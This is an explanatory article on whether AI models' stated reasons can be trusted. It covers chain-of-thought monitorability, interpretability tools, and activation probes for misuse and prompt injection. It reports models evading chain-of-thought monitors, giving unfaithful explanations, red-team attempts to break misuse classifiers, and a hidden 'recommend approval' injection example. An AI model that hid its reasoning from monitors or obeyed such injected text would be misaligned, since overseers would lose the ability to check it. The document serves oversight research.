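Some researchers think the hint test is too harsh. Exame describes a 2026 paper in which Zaman and Srivastava show that a hint can shape the written steps even when they don't mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed for not mentioning the hint passed other tests of faithfulness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises the separate problem that a model's explanations vary between runs, just as its answers do, so a single run proves little.

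These are good reasons to distrust the exact percentages, but they don't account for the omissions, because researchers have also found the omitted reasons in models' activations. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes to detect answers that a hint had produced. Probes applied before the model wrote anything did as well as a language model that read the whole chain of thought, and probes applied after the chain did better.

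### Whether an explanation predicts the next case

Hints are artificial, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues wanted a test that worked on ordinary cases. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), they start from the idea that if an explanation describes how a model decides, it should help an observer predict the model's decision on a similar case. They asked 18 models to classify short profiles, for example whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and to explain each answer. Other language models then predicted the answer for a profile that differed in at most two facts, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

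$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

where $A$ is the accuracy of the predictions. If predictions were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score would be 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations of the same answer by other models, even stronger ones. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some access to their own workings which outsiders lack.

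This is the best evidence that a stated reason carries information, and the profiles are closer to a loan file than exam questions are. But even for the best models, about two thirds of the wrong predictions remained, and between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predicting models at once. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

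Such cases did not usually involve protected characteristics. In the income task, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as frequent when the second profile had a different education level, while changes of sex, race or age made no difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly struggle to describe how they use the most relevant facts, and aren't hiding a social bias. (Models can even misdescribe how they added two numbers.)

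The bank can run a simpler version of the test if the letter contains a counterfactual, a statement of what would have changed the outcome, such as "We would have approved your loan if you earned €400 more a month." *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) counts such a statement as faithful if making the change flips the model's own decision. It also checks whether the change is small, since nearly any applicant would be approved with an extra €10,000 a month.

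### Reading the chain for warnings

A chain of thought can be useful even if it leaves out some causes of the answer. Korbak and colleagues, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, propose that an automated monitor read a model's chain and flag anything suspicious. The chain only has to contain enough for the monitor to notice misbehaviour, a property that researchers call monitorability. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring two parts of this property, legibility (whether a reader can follow the chain) and coverage (whether the chain contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer).

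Korbak and colleagues give two grounds for optimism about reading a model's chain of thought. On hard tasks, the model needs the chain as working memory, so some of its reasoning has to appear there. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning anyway, though nothing guarantees it. Developers have also mostly rewarded reasoning models for correct final answers without training the chain itself, whereas they train the final text to look helpful and harmless. The paper quotes one chain that reads, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". If an applicant hid the instruction "recommend approval" in a payslip, a similar line in the chain could alert the bank.

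They also call this opportunity fragile. Heavier training on results could make chains of thought drift away from readable language. Rewarding chains that look safe could teach a model to write them even when its actual reasoning is unsafe. New model designs could move the reasoning into the activations, where a monitor that reads the text would miss it.

OpenAI measures monitorability by having a second model, the monitor, answer questions about what the first one did. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three kinds of test. In an intervention test, the monitor must detect whether a planted change, such as a hint, influenced the answer. In a process test, it must identify which steps the model took on a problem with few possible solutions. In an outcome-property test, it must determine, for instance, whether the model cheated on a programming task. The score combines the share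 of real cases that the monitor catches with the share of other cases that it correctly clears, so a monitor that flags everything gets no credit. Monitors that could read the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only actions and final answers, and longer chains generally helped.

However, Astra's chains were less informative than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the September launch. Most of the decline came from shorter chains, some of them empty or nearly so. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared chains of equal length, but it did not close everywhere. In one test, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but the chain gave a rationale that looked independent of the opinion. Astra's final answers in the same test acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, which is the reverse of what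 Young found. The bank can't assume that the chain always discloses more than the final answer.

Astra is also better at following instructions about how to write its chain of thought. In March, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that models almost always failed at this, and that OpenAI found this reassuring. Astra often succeeds, and in some tests it evaded monitors. OpenAI stresses that it had mostly instructed the model to evade them, that it found no reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol.

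The argument that models need to write out their reasoning has weakened too. A forum post, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, estimates how long a task can take a person before Astra's success rate without a written chain of thought falls to half. The estimate is probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. Before Astra, the same project's median forecast was that models could pass 7 minutes on this measure by 2028. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the test set. But a loan officer might well assess a consumer loan in half an hour, so the bank shouldn't count on the model needing to write its reasons down.

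Models' reasoning may keep getting harder to monitor for commercial reasons. Inc. Russia summarises OpenAI research that attributes the loss of visibility since GPT-5 to architecture, training and cost savings as well as greater capability. A small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger model with a short one and is easier to monitor, but the long chain takes more computing. Astra reportedly uses a looped design, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard.

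Seeing a model's chain of thought doesn't always help a monitor. Exame reports that in a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, a monitoring model missed more than twice as many violations when it saw the full chain of thought and the record of actions as when it saw the actions alone. The cause is unknown, though the institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. In other published tests, the chain of thought revealed problems that the actions alone did not. It still seems worth reading, provided the monitor also checks what the model did.

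### What written explanations do to readers

An explanation helps readers if it leads them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional assistant that was sometimes wrong. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati gave high-school graduates university-entrance problems in science and mathematics, along with answers, half of which were wrong. Each kind of explanation was tested on 25 people.

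| Study | Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| | Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| | Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| | Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
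| | Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| | Summary of the chain | 66.0% | 51.0% |

In both studies, a one-sided explanation made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong, which is why their participants found wrong answers so convincing. Links reduced acceptance of wrong answers, though people clicked on them only about a quarter of the time. Explanations that contradicted themselves also reduced it, presumably because some readers noticed the contradictions. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites further experiments in which explanations increased reliance without improving the joint performance of people and AI, and in which citations raised trust even when they gave weak support.

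In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the model's full chain of thought judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same share as those who saw arguments for and against. The full chain raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. These results don't fully support the study's conclusions that only arguments for and against improved people's judgment and that chains of thought persuade regardless of correctness. Each group made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a difference between two groups has a standard error of around 7 points. Showing both sides looks promising, but the study is too small to rank it above the chain.

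Participants in the same study also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The one-sided argument rated highest, with 83% of ratings favourable, and the chain of thought lowest, with 56.5%. But a different model had written the arguments afterwards, about answers it hadn't produced. Participants had no way to tell, so they were judging how plausible the explanations seemed.

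Explanations also discouraged questions. When Kim and colleagues' assistant gave a wrong answer without links, 65% of participants were likely to ask a follow-up question if the answer had no explanation, compared with 28% if it had one. A fluent letter explaining a loan refusal might likewise make a borrower less likely to challenge the decision, although she has more at stake than someone answering trivia.

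### What the bank may infer from the letter

The reason in the letter is a hypothesis about the model, not a record of what it did, though it is probably better than an outsider's guess. The bank can learn more if the provider also supplies the chain of thought, but some providers withhold it or return it only in encrypted form.

The bank should investigate at once if the clinic payments appear in the chain as a reason against the customer, but it learns much less if they don't appear. Suppose the bank starts with a 10% chance that the payments influenced the recommendation, and that chains mention them only when they had an influence. If chains disclose such an influence 70% of the time, roughly Young's average, a chain that omits the payments lowers the chance to about 3%. At the 25% that Anthropic measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the chance falls only to 7.7%. If the bank has only the letter,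 and the model's final answers never disclose such influences, the chance stays at 10%. These figures assume that disclosure rates for planted hints also apply to clinic payments, which nobody has shown.

The bank should therefore test the stated reason by changing the file as before, once with a higher salary and once without the clinic payments. Because the answers vary, it should run each version 100 times and compare the refusal rate with that for the unchanged file. With a refusal rate near 73%, the difference has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so a large effect would be obvious but a small one would need more runs. In this case the clinic payments caused the refusal, so the bank can't send the letter as drafted. If it asks the model for a better reason, it should test that one too before sending it.

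## Reading the model's internal computation

The recommendation changed when someone deleted the clinic payments from the customer's file, so the bank knows that the payments mattered, but not how. The model may have counted them as one more monthly expense, or it may have inferred that she is ill and might lose her job. The bank could defend the first far more easily than the second. To find out which happened, researchers have to use the model's activations and weights to reconstruct the steps between the file and the word "refuse". They call this work mechanistic interpretability.

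### Why single neurons are hard to read

The feed-forward part of each layer contains thousands of neurons, units that each compute one number per token. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. One neuron might respond to both illness and missed payments, for example. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) showed that small networks learn to do this when the concepts rarely occur together.

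Suppose a tiny model has two neurons but must keep track of three facts. It can give each fact its own direction, 120 degrees from the others:

| Fact in the file | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 1 | 0 |
| Low income | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Clinic payments | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A reading of −0.5 on neuron 1 could mean low income or clinic payments, and telling them apart requires the reading on neuron 2 as well. If the file contains a missed payment and a low income, their vectors add up to (0.5, 0.87), which differs from the vector for any single fact. But if it contains all three facts, the vectors cancel to (0, 0), the same as an empty file. Superposition therefore works only when few concepts are present at once.

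Large models have room for many more concepts. The activations of gpt-oss-120b have 2,880 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically overlap by only about 2%, so the model could store far more than 2,880 concepts with little interference.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo superposition. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), used one to split a small language model's activations into features, directions that tend to correspond to one recognisable concept each. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $f$, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

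$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. In a common version, training adjusts the matrices and the offsets $b$ to minimise

$$L=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, so the network learns to represent each activation with only a few. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ have a fixed length because training could otherwise push the penalty towards zero by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening the columns to compensate. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and worse reconstructions.

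The two-neuron model illustrates both terms. If the encoder and the decoder use the three directions in the table, with no offsets, the encoder outputs strengths of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for the file with a missed payment and a low income. The two nonzero strengths correspond to the right facts, but the decoder rebuilds (0.25, 0.43), which is half the true length. The reconstruction term is 0.25 and the sparsity term is $\lambda$. Some error of this kind also remains in real sparse autoencoders.

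Training uses only numbers, so the features have no names. To label one, researchers read the passages where it is strongest and list the tokens it makes more likely. Features in early layers often respond to particular words, and those in late layers often promote particular words. The abstract features in the middle layers are the hardest to label. Another language model can propose labels, but in *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found human labels more reliable, though still fallible. They first labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5" because such sums tended to follow it in the example texts, but it represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9".

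### Switching a feature off or up

A feature might be active whenever the input is about illness and still have no effect on the recommendation. Researchers test for an effect by changing the feature's strength during the computation and watching the output. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they held this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge.

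Swapping features is a more precise test. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". They then suppressed the features for Texas and activated features for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model had identified the state as a step towards finding the capital, although they also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

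In the loan case, an engineer could suppress a feature labelled "poor health" and see whether the probability of refusal falls. But a large change to a feature is weaker evidence of what the model usually does, because it may put the model in a state that ordinary text never produces. For example, Lindsey and colleagues had to activate the synonym features at six times their normal strength to make the model give synonyms instead of antonyms.

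### Attribution graphs

Testing millions of features one at a time would take too long and wouldn't show how they work together. The two 2025 papers from Anthropic use attribution graphs to narrow the search. An attribution graph is a diagram that shows, for one prompt and one output token, which features were active and how strongly each contributed to the next.

The first step is to train a replacement for the feed-forward parts of the model. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts what a feed-forward part will output instead of rebuilding its input. With $x^{\ell}$ as the activation at layer $\ell$, it computes

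$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}x^{\ell}),\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le \ell}W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The sum lets a feature found in layer 5 contribute directly to the outputs of layer 5 and every later layer, so one feature can replace a chain of near-copies. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

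This replacement model is only a rough copy. For a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original in half of the test cases, which excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence. The second step therefore corrects the copy for the prompt under study. Researchers fix the attention weights at their values in the original and add error terms to make up for any differences in the replacement's output. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt.

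With the attention fixed, the influence of one feature on another becomes simple multiplication. If feature $s$ has strength $a_s$ and its connection to feature $t$ has weight $w_{s\to t}$, it contributes

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

A feature with strength 3 and a connection of 0.4 contributes 1.2. The total input to $t$ is the sum of all such contributions, including those from error terms and from the words of the prompt.

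Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program next removes the nodes and connections that have little influence on the output. This pruning typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explained. Researchers then group related features by hand, such as three that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts.

The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model, because the replacement model might produce the same output through different computations. The last step is therefore to change the features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

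### How a model added 36 and 59

For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku contains several parallel paths. One estimates the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a number near 92. Another determines the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which acts like an entry in a memorised addition table and shows that the sum ends in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

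Ameisen and colleagues tested this by reversing groups of features. When they reversed the features for the final 6, the last-digit path collapsed, while the estimate of the size mostly survived. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place, which fits the graph closely. The same logic predicts 92 when the final 9 is suppressed, but the model answered 91. The paths are probably real, but the graph doesn't capture everything that happens along them.

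Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had reached 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Its account of the ones is roughly right, since it does combine 6 and 9. But in the traced computation, it gets the tens from an estimate of the whole sum, without carrying. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process.

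The false account does little harm here because anyone can check that 95 is correct, but nobody can check a refusal that way.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs cover only a small part of what the model does.

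The method's biggest gap is that it doesn't explain attention. Because it fixes the attention weights, a graph can show that information came from a certain word but not why the model attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because "B" was the label of the correct option, but not how the model determined that 1945 was correct. The same problem would probably arise with a loan file, because much of the work is finding the few relevant lines among thousands of tokens.

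By default, the graphs also show only active features, but a model may refuse a loan partly because a feature for "reliable borrower" was suppressed. Their size is another obstacle. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has an average of 235 active features per token, so a file of 5,850 tokens would have about 1.4 million before pruning.

Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the replacement model and the original, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were reasonably similar, with a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match in direction. The differences grew over further layers, so short stretches of a graph are more reliable than a long chain from the file to the decision.

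### Are the features really in the model?

The error terms are often large. With the biggest transcoders, the reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capital letters. Almost every node on the disguised words was an error term, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace the model's refusal to its source. OpenAI researchers had found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). When they passed GPT-4's activations through an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model performed only as well as one trained with roughly a tenth of the computation.

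A second criticism is that the features depend on how the tool was trained. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same data from Llama-3-8B, changing only the random starting values. They report that when the autoencoders had 131,000 features each, only about 30% of the features were shared across runs. Size also affects the features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no single feature active on all of them. Larger transcoders tended to split concepts even more finely. Whether the bank finds a "poor health" feature in the model could therefore depend on who trained the tool and how large they made it.

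The most prominent criticism of sparse autoencoders came from Google DeepMind in March 2025. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests, including types absent from training. A simple linear probe trained directly on the activations did better than detectors built from sparse autoencoder features. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but didn't call them useless.

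Peng, Movva and colleagues replied with *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025). A probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect. If the bank already suspects that illness affects the decisions, it can supply examples and train a probe, which takes fewer resources and is probably more accurate. A sparse autoencoder might reveal an influence that nobody had thought to label. This seems a fair way to divide the tasks, though it gives up the early hope that features would be a complete list of the model's concepts. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still calls sparse autoencoders valuable and describes a new version that averages over whole turns of a conversation.

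Paulo and Belrose regard the features as a useful way to divide up the activations, though not necessarily the way the model divides them. On that view, unstable features can still be informative, as long as an intervention confirms each claim based on them.

### Words the model is ready to use

A newer method skips the learned features and uses the model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July, introduce the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change to an activation would affect what the model writes, now or later in the text. For layer $\ell$ they compute

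$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at token $t$, $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last-layer activation at the same or a later token, and the average runs over positions in 1,000 prompts. The averaging picks out what an activation generally disposes the model to say and filters out its effect in one particular sentence. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words.

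In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about an old painting while silently working out $3^2-2$. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" at early layers, "nine" at later ones and then "seven". None of these words appeared in the text it was writing. Interventions support this interpretation of the lens's output. After the model had silently chosen soccer as its sport, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", and the model named rugby.

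The J-space is the part of an activation that a few such word directions can describe. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, yet it has a large effect on what the model can report. In a version of the sport test with many categories, swapping only the J-space part of a concept brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest, which made up about 93% of the concept's variation, did so in 5%.

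However, much of the computation happens outside this space. When a text was in Spanish and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model said that the text was in French but kept writing in Spanish. If "illness" appeared in the lens while the model read the clinic payments, the bank would have a strong lead, but the payments could have affected the recommendation even if it didn't appear. They could have done so automatically, much as the Spanish text kept the model writing in Spanish.

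In its basic form, the lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token in the vocabulary, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Alongside the paper, Anthropic published *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. One contributor, Neel Nanda, leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and co-authored its critical 2025 report. He reproduced the core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and is convinced that models keep intermediate results in something like a working memory. He expects the lens to help suggest hypotheses, but also to miss important things and raise many false alarms.

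### Turning activations into sentences

A list of words such as "clinic, cost, risk" still leaves a lot to the reader's interpretation. Natural language autoencoders produce whole sentences instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, learns to turn an activation $h$ into a written description $z$. The other, the reconstructor, learns to turn the description back into an activation. As *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) summarises the method, training reduces the average error

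$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

where $\mathrm{AR}$ is the reconstructor. The idea is that a description must contain a lot of information about an activation if someone can rebuild the activation from it. The training was unstable when both networks began as exact copies. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the developers therefore first trained them on pairs of activations and summaries of the preceding text, which Claude had written.

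The weakness is that a false sentence can help the reconstruction as much as a true one. Suppose the verbalizer always writes "she lives in Lyon" when a file contains clinic payments. The reconstructor can learn that the phrase stands for clinic payments, and the error falls even though the customer lives elsewhere. Something like this seems to happen in practice, as *From Correlation to Cause* notes that the descriptions contain verifiably false claims about the input and that further training doesn't make these rarer.

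*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measures the problem by having a model score the true description of an activation against eight alternatives in each of 40 conversations. When the alternatives described other activations, the true description scored better in all 320 comparisons. When they described the same activation but with one, two or four claims falsified, it scored better in only 56% to 64% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. A description can thus be specific enough to identify the customer's file and still be wrong about why the model refused her.

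Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that longer training makes the descriptions better at predicting what the model will do but also adds more unsupported details. Chen proposes training the verbalizer on the whole range of activations that fit a description, which kept the gains and slowed the growth of false details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used several measures, including whether the descriptions reveal that a hint misled the model. All the measures improved early in training, but some later got worse. Bazzani and Mossing also reduced the number of false claims by drawing on several layers and positions, along with other changes.

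These descriptions are the most readable output of any method here, so readers are most likely to believe them too quickly. If the bank read in one that the model had inferred an illness, it would still need to test the claim, for instance by relabelling the clinic payments as gym fees of the same amount. If the refusals stopped, they had depended on more than the monthly cost.

### Training a model to be readable

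All these tools interpret models that were not designed to be interpretable. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers instead designed small models to be easier to interpret. They trained them on computer code while forcing almost all the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For simple tasks, the parts of the network needed for the task were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of equal quality. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detected quotation marks, another distinguished single from double, and an attention head carried the result to the end of the text.

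This is closer to a full explanation than any attribution graph of a commercial model. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and the tasks were far simpler than assessing a loan. A provider is unlikely to use that much extra computation for its main product.

### Who can run these methods

| Method | Access to the model | Work needed first |
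|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Read activations, and change them for causal tests | Train the autoencoder on activations from a large body of text |
| Attribution graph | Weights and activations, with the ability to change activations | Train transcoders for all the layers |
| Jacobian lens | Weights and backward passes | Average over a set of prompts |
| Natural language autoencoder | Weights and activations | Train two modified copies of the model |
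| Weight-sparse model | Control of the original training | Train the whole model from scratch |

The Jacobian lens takes the least compute to set up. Nanda reports that ten prompts of 128 tokens work well, with one backward pass per prompt for each number in an activation. For a model as wide as gpt-oss-120b, ten prompts take 28,800 backward passes.

The bank cannot run any of these methods on a closed service, because the interface does not return activations or allow changes to a feature partway through the computation. If the provider ran the analysis instead, the bank would again have to trust the results.

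With an open model, the bank could do much of the work itself. The free program *circuit-tracer* builds attribution graphs for models that already have trained transcoders, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues said in a forum post about their paper that they had released trained autoencoders for popular open models. But the bank couldn't reliably learn from a graph of an open model why the provider's model refused the customer, so it would have to use the open model for the loan decisions as well.

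## Using internal signals to find attacks and hidden faults

A provider can use a model's activations to protect its service even if nobody can fully explain them. It may only need to know whether a request asks for help with a crime, or whether a document contains an instruction aimed at the model. The provider has to check every request, so each check must take little compute.

### Linear probes and false alarms

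The usual tool is a linear probe, which takes an activation $x$ from one layer and computes a score:

$$s=\sigma(w\cdot x+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $w$ contains one weight for each number in the activation, $b$ is a single number, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. The probe flags the request if the score is above a threshold. Suppose the activation has only two numbers, (1.5, −0.5), and the probe has $w=(2,-1)$ and $b=-1$. The sum is 2.5 and the score is 0.92, so the probe would flag the request at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.95.

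To find $w$ and $b$, researchers collect examples labelled $y=1$ for harmful and $y=0$ for harmless. They then adjust $w$ and $b$, leaving the model unchanged, to minimise the average of $-y\log s-(1-y)\log(1-s)$, which is large when the probe gives the wrong label a high probability. A probe on one layer of gpt-oss-120b would have only 2,881 numbers to learn.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the probe flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful ones that it misses. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate but raises the false-negative rate. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ten million harmless requests a day produce 10,000 false alarms. If the service also receives 100 harmful requests and the probe catches 90 of them, fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. Blocking every flagged request would block about 110 harmless requests for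 each harmful one, so providers mostly use probes to decide which requests to examine further.

### Screening requests for misuse

Probes are cheap because the model computes the activations anyway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate model with 4 billion weights as a monitor would take about 8 billion. (The probe does need readable activations, which is a difficulty for a service that promises not to see the prompt.)

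In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Long prompts were the most difficult. A basic linear probe missed 99% of the attacks in them because it averages its result over all the tokens, and a harmful request of 100 tokens hardly changes an average over 900,000. A version that used the maximum of a moving average missed under 2%, but it flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

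The probe they selected is no longer linear. It passes the activations through a small neural network, averages the results over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. They compared it with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which they prompted to judge the same requests:

| Test set | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless requests flagged** | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
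| Security questions that resemble attacks | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long coding prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | |
| Short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks that another model had disguised | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe did nearly as well overall at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain to Flash gave a lower error than either achieved alone, though the error bars are wide. Google has used these findings in probes that now run in Gemini. The rates in the table aren't production rates, because the test sets differ from the training data by design and include many hard cases. But no provider would want to block requests based on this probe alone, since a false-positive rate of 0.7% would mean blocking 70,000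 of every ten million harmless requests.

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built a similar two-stage system to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores each conversation while Claude is writing. If the score is high enough, a second classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the conversation, and the system combines the two scores. In a trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, ten million requests would lead to 550,000 second checks and 5,000 refusals. Some of those refusals would be justified, so fewer than 5,000 would be mistaken.

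Testers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the system. In about 198,000 attempts they found one serious weakness, and no attack got detailed answers to all eight test questions. At the rate for Anthropic's previous system, testers would have found an average of 3.7 such weaknesses in that many attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The new system is probably stronger, but one success is too few to estimate by how much. Experts outside the testing programme had broken an intermediate version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

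The probe can do this without being interpretable. Its weights define a direction in activation space, but training doesn't ensure that this direction matches a concept people would recognise. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so it may be responding partly to the subject matter. Probes can also fail badly on unfamiliar inputs. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious requests were over 98% accurate on data like their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other data.

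### Finding instructions hidden in documents

An applicant who hides "recommend approval" in a payslip is attempting a prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in material the model reads while doing its task. *Get my drift?* (2024) describes an early detector that applies a linear probe to the change in the model's activations from before it reads outside text to after, on the premise that a document should give the model information without changing its task.

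*DriftNet* (2026) cites a study in which later probes achieved an AUROC above 0.90 on eight models. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

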